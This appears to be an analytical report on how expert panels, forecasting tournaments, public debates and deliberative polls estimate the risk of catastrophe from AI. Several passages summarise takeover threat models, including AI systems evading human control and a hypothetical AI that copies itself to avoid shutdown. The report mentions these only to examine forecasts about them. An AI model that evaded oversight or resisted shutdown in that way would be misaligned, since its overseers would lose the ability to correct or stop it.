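| MIT Delphi study | The researchers invite some, and others volunteer | A core research team | No participant | A spread of ratings and unsigned comments | An average |
| 2023 statement | The organisers invite signatories | The organisers | Nobody, though anyone can refuse to sign | Missing names | One sentence and the signatures |
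| IPCC | Governments nominate authors | Scientists | Governments, in the summary | Governments can ask to have objections recorded | A summary that governments have approved |

### Whose influence, and how many independent opinions?

Any panel that governments set up can be criticised as open to political pressure. The two AI reviews have similar safeguards against this. Their authors had full discretion over the content, and both reviews avoid telling governments what to do. These safeguards protect them better than the IPCC's procedure does, but governments still nominate or appoint people, and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, helps to run the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report. Neither review shows any sign that a government changed a finding, though pressure on the choice of members or topics would be hard to see from outside.

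Companies may have more influence than governments. The Council on Foreign Relations article points out that four of the UN panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, some of which have been accused of suppressing their own employees' unfavourable research. The panel can reply that four people can't outvote 36 and that all its members serve as individuals. The more serious problem, described in the panel's own report, is that companies design most of the safety tests for their AI systems and government experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share. A panel with no industry members would still depend on that evidence.

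The panels also share many people. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and signed the 2023 statement. Two other members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the safety report. At least six of that report's writers also co-wrote the Delphi study, and many of the study's writers took part in it as experts. This overlap is natural in a young field with few specialists, and it doesn't make any of them wrong. But it does mean that agreement between the panels is weaker evidence than a newspaper reader may assume, because the panels are not fully independent.

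A standard formula shows how quickly a shared outlook reduces the value of a large panel. If n people make equally large errors, and r is the correlation between any two people's errors, their average is only as reliable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

people whose errors are independent. Suppose that r is 0.1, a fairly weak correlation chosen only for illustration. The 34 people who rated the least-covered risk in the Delphi study would then be worth about 8 independent experts, and the 163 who rated the most-covered one would be worth between 9 and 10. Inviting more people with similar training and worries adds almost nothing. The study's confidence intervals don't reflect this problem, because they measure how much the average might vary between samples of similar people, and not how far all of them might be wrong in the same direction.

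The panels' best reply is to include people who disagree. Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that estimates of the probability of extinction are too unreliable for policy, both worked on the International AI Safety Report, Narayanan as a senior adviser and Kapoor as a writer. The UN panel draws its members from every region of the world. Saeri and colleagues also sought a varied group, though 79% of their participants came from Europe or North America. Including people of different nationalities may reduce shared errors less than including people with different opinions, since computer scientists in Nairobi and Toronto may have read the same papers.

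A panel can also create a false impression of consensus, and the Delphi study is the clearest case. On who was vulnerable and who was responsible, Saeri and colleagues reported consensus only if at least 90% of answers fell within one point of the median and more than 60% fell exactly on it. They applied no such test to the probabilities of catastrophe, because participants had spread their points over several levels. The panel therefore never claimed to agree on these probabilities, which are the study's best-known result. When participants chose the three risks that concerned them most, no risk appeared on more than 27% of the lists.

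Saeri and colleagues reported all this, and a single number is easier to use than a chart with 24 curves. An average also gives more information than the phrase "some experts". But they could have added, for each risk, the median and the share of raters who put the chance of catastrophe above 10%, which would have shown the disagreement and still been simple. They have made their data public, so a journalist who wanted a more accurate headline could work out both.

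## How accurate are specialists' forecasts, and does debate bring them together?

Well-informed people estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at anything from about one in a thousand to near certainty. A panel can report that range, but narrowing it requires either a track record that shows whose forecasts to trust or arguments that change people's minds. Researchers have been looking for both since 2022, but have had little success with either on extinction.

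### Catastrophe by default, or a normal technology

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and his colleague Nate Soares expect catastrophe by default. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) summarises the main claims of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*: nothing will stop AI at the human level; the goals developers specify in training won't be the ones that matter once a system can rewrite itself; and engineers can't inspect what a system is planning, because they grow neural networks instead of designing them. Someone who doubts even one of these claims, perhaps because present training methods seem to produce roughly the right goals, can end up with a much lower estimate of the risk.

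Yoshua Bengio thinks catastrophe is plausible but doesn't treat it as the default outcome. In March 2026 he told Canada's House of Commons that models able to evade human control were "on the horizon", and he worries most about systems that act instead of just answering questions. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC in September that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but he also said that nobody knows how to estimate it. The same week, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

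Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal technology". They expect it to spread over decades, as electricity did, because companies, laws and habits change more slowly than software. They think society can manage most of its dangers with familiar tools such as audits and liability. Better test scores alone won't settle their disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares, because both sides can see the same scores as support for their views. An AI system could improve very quickly in the laboratory and still take decades to change the economy.

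### What AI researchers answer, and how the question changes it

The best-known figures on how many specialists hold each view come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It published its fourth survey in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports the main results.

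The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. That date was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. But when AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, the date was 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that are better and cheaper at every task should be able to do every job, yet the date for occupations is 56 years later than the 2042 date for tasks. AI Impacts can't fully explain the difference. Perhaps "occupation" makes people think of judges and nurses, whom society may not want to replace, while "task" makes them think of software.

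Respondents put the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power at a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%, up from 5% and 16.2% a year earlier. The wording of the question affects these answers too. In the 2023 survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, respondents asked about the chance that people's inability to control AI would cause such an outcome gave a median of 10%, twice that of respondents asked about any cause involving AI. A narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so mentioning loss of control must have made the danger easier to imagine.

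The doubling of the median between 2023 and 2024 exaggerates the change in opinion. People tend to answer in round numbers, and in 2024 only 51% of respondents gave 10% or more. If a few in every hundred had said 5% instead, the median would have fallen below 10%. In 2023, between 38% and 51% had already given at least 10%, depending on the question. Researchers probably did become somewhat more worried, as the small rise in the mean suggests, but they did not become twice as worried.

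AI Impacts invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses, and about 10% replied. It analysed 1,580 responses after removing people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because the survey sampled people who had published at six academic venues, where those companies now publish less. These researchers' estimates can be much higher. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving put the chance of extinction at about one half, and Neel Nanda at no less than 10%, which he called absurdly high. But Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and says they are not representative.

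Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, concludes that the field can't agree on anything, because a quarter of researchers answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more. That goes a little too far, since about three-quarters of the respondents gave at least 1%. One of Hanania's readers replied that a 2% chance of extinction and a 17% chance call for much the same policy. Many researchers seem to agree. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. People can share that preference while holding very different estimates, so the survey doesn't show that researchers have come closer on the risk itself.

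### Four months of paid argument

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament tested whether people with opposing views could persuade one another. From June to October, 80 superforecasters and 89 specialists forecast risks from AI, nuclear weapons and disease, and answered dozens of shorter-run questions. They began alone, then revised their forecasts as they discussed them in teams. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organizers hoped that combining the specialists' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction would produce good estimates.

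The organisers paid for accuracy where they could measure it. For questions about the distant future, they rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts and gave prizes for explanations that persuaded others. Participants therefore had a financial reason to argue well and to understand the other side.

Few forecasters changed their minds during the debate. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), the median specialist ended with a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster with 1%. They differed most on AI, with medians of 3% and 0.38%, and least on nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. Part of the disagreement therefore seems to be about how fragile humanity is in general, which an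 argument about neural networks would hardly resolve.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a less flattering explanation, that participants may have looked for evidence that they were right. If they had weighed the evidence carefully, their forecasts should have moved closer together over the four months. People who look for confirmation can keep disagreeing, especially when nobody will ever show them to be wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. This pattern fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because someone who expects AI to become dangerous only in the 2040s should also give ordinary forecasts for 2024.

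In comments on the institute's announcement, one participant complained that feedback on his arguments often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten the details, and that his team was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another missed being able to call people and question their assumptions. About half of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The specialists were also an unusual group. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes a strong interest in extinction risks, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The tournament shows that these people did not persuade one another when arguing mostly in writing, but better conversations might have changed more minds.

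### Searching for the question that divides them

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes an attempt at better conversations. In April and May 2023, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The worried participants were all specialists, recommended by people in effective altruism and by staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median worried participant 31.

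At the start of the debate, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 25%, and the sceptics' was 0.10%. By the end, the estimates were 20% and 0.12%. The debate may have caused little of even this small change, because many participants said the arguments were not the reason they changed their estimates.

Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two sides closer. Good cruxes are hard to find. In an invented example, a worried forecaster puts the risk at 20%, a sceptic puts it at 1%, and they consider as a possible crux whether testers will find by 2030 that an AI system can copy itself and avoid being shut down.

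| | Chance of such a finding | Risk estimate now | Estimate if testers find it | Estimate if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried forecaster | 50% | 20% | 25% | 15% |
| Sceptic | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| Gap in percentage points | | 19 | 19.5 | 14.5 |

If the true chance of the finding is 30%, halfway between their two forecasts, the gap will average 0.3 × 19.5 + 0.7 × 14.5 = 16 points, three fewer than now. It shrinks only because they disagree about how likely the finding is. Someone with consistent beliefs can't expect to become more worried, because if she did, she should already be more worried. So if both forecasters gave the finding the same probability, each would expect the average gap to stay at 19 points, however much the news might change their forecasts.

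A good crux therefore has to be a near-term question on which the two sides already disagree, and there were surprisingly few of these. In the 2022 tournament, the participants most and least worried about AI gave similar forecasts on 45 shorter-run indicators. One of the best questions in the follow-up resembled the invented one. It asked whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find such abilities by 2030. Even learning the answer would, on average, close only about one point of the gap.

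The search did reveal what would persuade each side. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, but said that real demonstrations of AI seeking power or developing lethal technology would move them. The worried group cared more about whether researchers learn to make AI systems pursue the intended goals. The sceptics also reasoned from the precedent that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group pointed out that when a more intelligent species arrives, as humans did on most continents, less intelligent ones often die out. The institute also asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

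The institute found moderate evidence that misunderstanding was not the problem, because both sides could summarise the other's arguments well. One reader of the results disagreed, noting that the sceptics' summary left out the first point in the worried group's own, that humanity's survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely. The omission matters because, if survival depends on many successes, the reassuring forecast is the one with many steps, and the burden of proof is reversed.

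Another reader thought the sceptics' refusal to change their views was strong evidence against the worried side, since an argument that can't persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records is probably weak. He also suspected that worried specialists had more to lose by changing their minds, because their life's work depends on the danger being real. These are fair points, but the sceptics earned their records mostly on questions about politics and economics over a year or two, where assuming slow change usually works. We can't tell from those records whether they would recognise an exception.

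### Near forecasts that have come due

The tournament's first results tested whether specialists or superforecasters understood AI better. The Forecasting Research Institute found the two groups about equally accurate across all the questions that had resolved, but the results on AI were different.

| What AI achieved | Probability from specialists | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
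| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. On the Olympiad question, their probabilities would earn Brier scores of 0.84 and 0.95, far worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. But the same advances in language models lie behind all four results, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four independent ones.

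On climate technology, expecting faster progress made specialists less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, the specialists by more. The climate and AI forecasts came from different specialists, but both sets of specialists expected faster progress in their own field than the superforecasters did. The AI specialists may have done better because they understood AI, or because they shared an enthusiasm that happened to be right.

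Forecasters do not always underestimate AI. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the research organisation Epoch AI checked another set of forecasts. The median forecast was about right on two difficult tests, one in mathematics and one in AI research, and fairly close on two others. It was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, apparently in part because some forecasters went by how hard the test sounded instead of extending the existing trend.

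In the tournament, forecasters' accuracy on questions about the near future was almost unrelated to how much they worried about the distant future. The evidence may not become much clearer until the next group of questions is due in 2030.

### The same questions for specialists, superforecasters and the public

Since 2025 the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which each month asks AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public the same questions. The table combines results from two 2026 surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers 20 April to 11 May, and its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers 19 May to 10 June. All figures are medians except those in the last row.

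| Question | Specialists | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest software task that AI will complete with 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year in which AI will do this for eight-hour tasks | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Chance by 2050 of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 62% | 70% | 35% |
| Share expecting AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

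METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to do it. When the first survey opened, the record at 80% success was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The question asks for the highest value by the end of the year, so the public's median was already too low. The other two medians were less than half an hour above the new record, with more than seven months left. A few participants may have seen the result before they answered.

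The specialists' April forecast of 3.4 hours implied that the record would double about every seven months, which is the slow end of the four-to-seven-month range that the UN's scientific panel cites for such tasks. At the fast end, the record would have passed six hours by December.

Specialists had underestimated progress in an earlier survey too. In November and December 2025, the median specialist expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years early. However, a reader noted that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had solved one each, but together they had solved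 three. Each problem counts for almost seven percentage points, so this miss is weaker evidence than METR's measurement.

Members of the public are less alarmed in LEAP than in the opinion polls. They give a serious AI-driven event about half the probability that specialists and superforecasters do, though they are less hopeful about AI's overall effect. This combination is reasonable if people expect AI to make life worse in undramatic ways. In the first survey, two-thirds of the public and about the same share of specialists thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

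Specialists also estimated the chance that AI will cause a much larger catastrophe by 2100, in which more than a tenth of the world's population dies within five years. Their median estimate is 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. A headline could easily quote the 10% without mentioning the condition. The difference between the two estimates also doesn't show how much risk faster progress would add by itself, because a world with rapid progress would probably differ in other ways, such as how fiercely countries competed.

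*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) argues that even the slowest of LEAP's scenarios for AI progress describes AI close to human level by 2030, which leaves no suitable choice for someone who expects less. But the institute describes that scenario as AI that is merely a capable assistant.

*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises a figure that the institute presented as specialists' probability of rapid progress. But the survey asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of progress. Someone who answers 25% may think there is a one-in-four chance that progress will be rapid and everybody will recognise it, or may be sure that progress will be moderate but expect a quarter of the panel to misjudge it.

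LEAP also provides weak evidence that events bring forecasters together more than debate does. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, participants rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a scale where 7 means the technology of a decade, such as credit cards, and 8 the technology of a century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the specialists' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17, without any organised attempt at persuasion. The superforecasters had underestimated AI by more in 2022, so it makes sense that they moved further. But the question was about importance rather than danger, so the result doesn't show that the two groups now agree about extinction.

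### What a good record is worth, and what an average hides

A specialist's record on short-term questions is a good reason to trust her forecasts for next year. It is also some evidence about how fast AI will improve over a decade, since someone who keeps underestimating progress probably misunderstands it. In 2022 the superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 when they assumed that AI would match humans or transform the economy by 2070. Since they underestimated progress, they should presumably be more worried now than they were then, though even four times their original 0.38% is only about half of the specialists' 3%.

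Forecasters' track records are much weaker evidence about what would happen after AI overtook people. Both sides in the 2023 follow-up expected AI to do so by 2100, but they disagreed about whether such systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill every human being, and how well society would respond. A correct forecast of a mathematics score isn't a test of any of these beliefs. A non-specialist can therefore take someone's view of how fast AI will progress more seriously if that person predicted the Olympiad result, but has little reason to adopt their probability of extinction.

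Averages can also hide disagreement. If ten specialists all say 10%, they share one view of the risk. If five say 0.1% and five say 19.9%, the average is still 10%, but none of them believes that figure, and at least five must be badly wrong. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in specialists' forecasts to each person's own uncertainty and about half to disagreement between people.

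The 2023 follow-up is close to that second case. If all 22 participants had given their group's final median, the average would have been about 10%, which is half the worried group's estimate and more than 80 times the sceptics'. Using the overall median wouldn't help, because it would have depended on whom the organisers invited. One more worried participant would have made it 20%, and one more sceptic would have made it 0.12%. Reporting each group's median separately avoids this problem.

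The median answer among AI Impacts' respondents was also 10%, but their answers were spread more evenly, with a quarter at 1% or below and a quarter at 25% or above. The headline "Experts put the risk at 10%" could describe either group, and a reader would need to see the spread of answers to know which.

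## Do people judge AI risk better after hearing and questioning experts?

People at a public talk, a debate or a citizens' assembly can ask experts why they put the risk at, say, 10%, which they can't do when they only read the figure. Organisers often survey people before and after these events. The surveys show that some people change their minds and some learn new facts, but the organisers at Harvard, at Stanford and in Switzerland did not test whether people's estimates of AI risk became more accurate.

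### One speaker, or two on each side

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to an event at Harvard about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections he had collected from colleagues and people who work on AI safety. For example, he asked whether language models might be safer than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing and so may interpret human goals better. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes.

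Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. The survey asked how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, and the median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80% (midpoints 50% and 70%).

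The mean rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median overstates the change because it can only move by a whole range at a time. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one the second time, and six chose a lower one.

Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine gave a higher estimate afterwards and none gave a lower one, and the group's average rose by 12 percentage points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. We would expect this pattern whether the event had informed people, since those who knew least had the most to learn, or merely persuaded them, since newcomers know fewer counterarguments. Kestin and Soares also asked about prior knowledge only after the event, when people who had just heard many new arguments might decide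 that they had known very little before.

The share of people who were very or completely confident in their estimate rose from 17% to 28%. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had gained clarity, but it could equally be the effect of spending an hour with a fluent advocate. A newcomer who learned how widely specialists disagree might well become less confident, and would be better calibrated as a result.

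The audience had chosen to attend an event with an alarming title. Its median estimate at the start was already ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023, and it then rose further. The audience could still be right, because the researchers may have underestimated the risk and, unlike the audience, were not asked to assume unimpeded development. But the survey could not show whether the audience had moved in the right direction.

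The study also had no control group of similar people who answered twice without attending, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the discussion. Some people may have wanted to please the speaker, although the survey was anonymous. Of the 129 people who answered beforehand, 40 did not answer again. If all 40 had kept their original estimates, the share moving up would fall from 33% to 22%. The two people on stage also wrote the study, and one of them had written the book under discussion. They list most of the study's weaknesses themselves.

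An audience that hears both sides may react differently. On 22 June 2023, the Canadian series Munk Debates sold out a Toronto concert hall for a debate on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio and the MIT researcher Max Tegmark argued that it does, against Yann LeCun of Meta and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute (Munk Debates, *Munk Dialogue on AI*, 2023). In the opening vote, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion and 33% disagreed. Munk Debates reported that only 3% had changed their opinions by the end, in the sceptics' favour.

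More than 3% of the audience may have changed their minds. If the 3% is the difference between two totals, as is usual in such votes, 10% of the audience could have switched to the sceptics while 7% switched the other way. A yes-or-no vote also misses changes of degree. Someone whose estimate of the risk fell from 60% to 10% could still vote that AI poses a threat.

The Harvard audience's views shifted towards those of the only advocate on stage, while the Toronto audience's views hardly changed. The comparison is rough because the events were almost three years apart and the audiences answered different questions. Still, it suggests that the choice of speakers affects what an audience believes afterwards, which is a problem for anyone who treats those beliefs as an informed judgment.

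### How a deliberative poll works

A deliberative poll is designed to avoid several of these weaknesses. Colorado Politics (2026) traces the method to James Fishkin, who began developing it in the late 1980s, ran the first such poll in Britain in 1994 and later founded the Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford University. It has five steps:

1. A polling firm surveys a random sample of the public and asks who would be willing to take part. The organisers invite some of the volunteers and keep others as a control group.
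2. The organisers prepare a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee, which should include people from opposing sides, checks it for balance.
3. Participants discuss the proposals in small groups and agree on questions for the experts.
4. Experts who disagree with one another answer those questions in front of everyone.
5. The participants and the control group answer the original survey again.

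Many of Stanford's polls now take place by video. Software moderates the small groups: it manages the queue of speakers, prompts people who haven't spoken and intervenes when someone is uncivil.

The control group shows how much opinion would have changed without the event. The effect of deliberation is then

effect = (participants after − participants before) − (control group after − control group before).

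Meta, the owner of Facebook, used this method in October 2023 for what it called a Community Forum, in this case an organised online meeting of lay people. Over a weekend, 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should behave. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, report the results. One proposal would have let chatbots use people's past conversations without telling them. On a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support), American participants' average fell from 5.11 to 4.15. The control group's average also fell, from 5.14 to 4.77, so the effect was

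(4.15 − 5.11) − (4.77 − 5.14) = −0.96 + 0.37 = −0.59.

People who stayed at home changed more than a third as much as the participants did. In a survey like the one at Harvard, the participants' entire change would have looked like an effect of the event.

Chang and colleagues made this comparison for 36 proposals in each of four countries and found a statistically significant effect in 30 of the 144 cases. Chance would produce about seven, so deliberation did change some opinions. In the United States, though, only four of the 36 effects were significant, and chance would produce about two.

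Chang and colleagues reply that an unchanged opinion is also a result, because participants who keep their view after hearing the arguments against it have considered it more carefully than people who answer an ordinary poll. This seems right for questions about what chatbots should be allowed to do. But on a question of fact, such as how likely an accident is, someone may listen carefully to both sides and still be badly wrong.

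### More favourable to AI, and less undecided

People tend to leave these events with a better opinion of AI. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) lists results from ten national samples between 2023 and 2025 in its report on a later forum about AI glasses and other wearable devices. In all ten, a larger share said after deliberating that AI had a positive impact on their lives. The increase ranged from 1.1 percentage points in South Africa to 11.8 in Turkey. In the latest American sample, which the report attributes to two different forums, the share rose from 38.2% to 47.2%. If opinion were equally likely to rise or fall, it would rise in all ten samples about once in a thousand times.

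The reason for this change is harder to establish. Participants may have discovered that AI was more useful than they had thought, in which case their view became more accurate. They may also have tried it themselves. In the 2023 forum, the share of American participants who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose from 59.5% to 71.3% between the two surveys. Or they may have liked the technology more because they had enjoyed a weekend arranged by its makers. The lab doesn't compare the ten increases with changes in the control groups, so some might have happened anyway.

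Another possibility is that undecided people picked a side. In November 2025, 319 Americans took part in the forum on wearables. One proposal was that AI glasses should decide what to record but ask the wearer's permission first. Support rose from 41.3% to 46.0% and opposition rose from 29.4% to 32.9%, while the share with no answer fell from 14.9% to 4.4%. The average rating on the ten-point scale barely moved. The table of positive views omits the shares who were negative or undecided, so we can't tell whether undecided people also picked a side on those questions.

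A drop in undecided answers is not always an improvement. If someone has no idea how likely AI is to escape human control, "don't know" is an honest answer, and she should change it only if she has learned something relevant to the question.

Although participants' opinion of AI improved, they became less accepting of some features that a company selling chatbots and AI glasses might want to offer. In the 2023 forum, support for letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user fell in all four countries. In the wearables forum, opposition to glasses that choose what to record rose from 54.7% to 72.7%.

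### What people learn

The Stanford researchers' closest measure of accuracy was participants' knowledge. They asked five multiple-choice questions before and after the wearables forum. The table shows the share of participants who answered correctly.

| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| What "frontier AI" means (the most advanced systems) | 51% | 79% |
| What AI wearables are | 46% | 60% |
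| What it means for a language model to "hallucinate" (to make things up) | 38% | 55% |
| How AI models learn | 40% | 47% |
| What kind of data language models use | 12% | 13% |

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab concludes that deliberation clarified definitions but did not necessarily improve people's understanding of how AI works. That understanding matters for judging risk because specialists' disagreements about loss of control are partly about what AI systems learn in training. Someone can know what a hallucination is and still be unable to follow that dispute.

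The 2023 forum had similar results. The largest gains in all four countries were on the meaning of "hallucination", where correct answers in Germany rose from 39.5% to 60.0%. On how chatbots work, correct answers rose from 29.5% to 37.3% in the United States and fell slightly in Brazil. These gains are fairly small, given that the briefing materials contained all the answers. On questions with a single right answer, "don't know" responses fell as correct answers rose, and Chang and colleagues infer that people were filling gaps in their knowledge, not necessarily correcting false beliefs. It is harder to change the mind of someone who arrives convinced that AI risk is science fiction or that doom is certain.

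Some participants may not have read the briefing. In *California Considers*, a report on another of its polls, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab says it hopes people will read the whole document but tells them not to worry if they can't. Videos of about five minutes cover each session's subject. This is considerate to people with jobs and children, and it probably keeps many of them from dropping out. But participants described as "informed" may have learned most of what they know about the subject from a short video and a conversation with strangers.

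Neither forum's report compares participants' gains in knowledge with the control group's. People who see the same quiz twice may look up the answers in between, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to the experts or the discussion.

### Who comes, and who stays

Chang and colleagues claim too much when they describe the participants in the 2023 forum as highly representative and apply the results to each country's general population. YouGov recruited the participants from panels of people who had signed up to answer surveys, so the starting sample was not truly random. It interviewed more than 16,000 people, of whom a third expressed interest and about 9% eventually took part. The researchers weighted the results by characteristics such as age, sex and education, but weighting of this kind cannot correct for unusual curiosity about AI. Less than a year after ChatGPT's release, roughly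 60% of participants had used it or something like it.

Dropout also weakens the comparison with the control group. Only 39% of the people invited to the forum took part, whereas 74% of the control group completed the second survey. The control group therefore included more people who would have declined to spend a weekend discussing chatbots. In Germany, the two groups differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals before anyone had deliberated. Chance alone would produce about two such differences. Chang and colleagues respond that the gaps were small and that both groups leaned the same way on each proposal.

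Subtracting the earlier answers removes any constant difference between the groups, but it doesn't help if the groups would have changed differently anyway. The largest German effect, 1.0 point, was on whether chatbots should rely mainly on sources from the user's own country. Slightly more than half of it came from a fall in support in the control group, and the rest from a rise among participants. It is hard to see why people who only answered two surveys would support the idea less the second time.

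In India, even fewer people stayed to the end. Serban's *Deliberating AI in India* reports that 1,068 people answered a baseline survey. Of the 570 then placed in the deliberating group or the control group, 271 completed the final survey. Dropout alone can't create an apparent change in opinion if researchers compare each remaining person's answers with her own earlier ones. But the people who stayed may be easier to persuade than those who left, and the published effect describes only the people who stayed.

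### Forty citizens in Lausanne

A citizens' assembly also brings together randomly selected people, but it is usually smaller, lasts longer and writes its own recommendations. In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland spent two weekends discussing AI at EPFL, the federal institute of technology in Lausanne. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses, 734 people answered a questionnaire, and 177 of those were willing to give up four days. The organisers then drew 40 names, weighting the draw so that the group would resemble the population in age, sex, education and politics.

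The report is unusually open about the effect of relying on volunteers. University graduates made up 44% of questionnaire respondents and 49% of volunteers. The weighted draw reduced their share to 37.5%. People on the political right were also less likely to volunteer, and the draw only partly corrected this.

On the first day, the members heard an introduction to AI from Marcel Salathé, a professor at the EPFL AI Center, and talked with two members of parliament. They heard more experts on the second day and identified eight groups of issues, which they reduced to five on the third. On the last day they approved 20 proposals, including a federal office for AI, a label for work made by humans, a task force on cybercrime, and a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses.

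Jobs became one of the five issues, but loss of control did not. In the earlier questionnaire, 63% of people were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable, compared with 59% for job losses. The members came closest to loss of control in their preamble, where they called AI a "good servant, bad master" and asked for limits on its ability to make decisions by itself.

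One possible reason is that the 40 members worried less about it than the 734 respondents. They may also have thought that Switzerland could do more about retraining than about laboratories in California. But what the experts said probably mattered too, because people can hardly weigh a danger that no speaker explains to them. According to the report, Salathé's introduction covered the history of AI, how it works, the resources it needs, open models and Swiss initiatives, and the politicians discussed digital sovereignty, governance, data security and regulation.

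At the end, 39 members completed another survey. As in the Stanford polls, they viewed AI more favourably on average than at the start, and the change was statistically significant. The EPFL AI Center and the Mercator foundation funded the assembly, and no technology company did, so company sponsorship can't be the only reason people come to view AI more favourably at such events.

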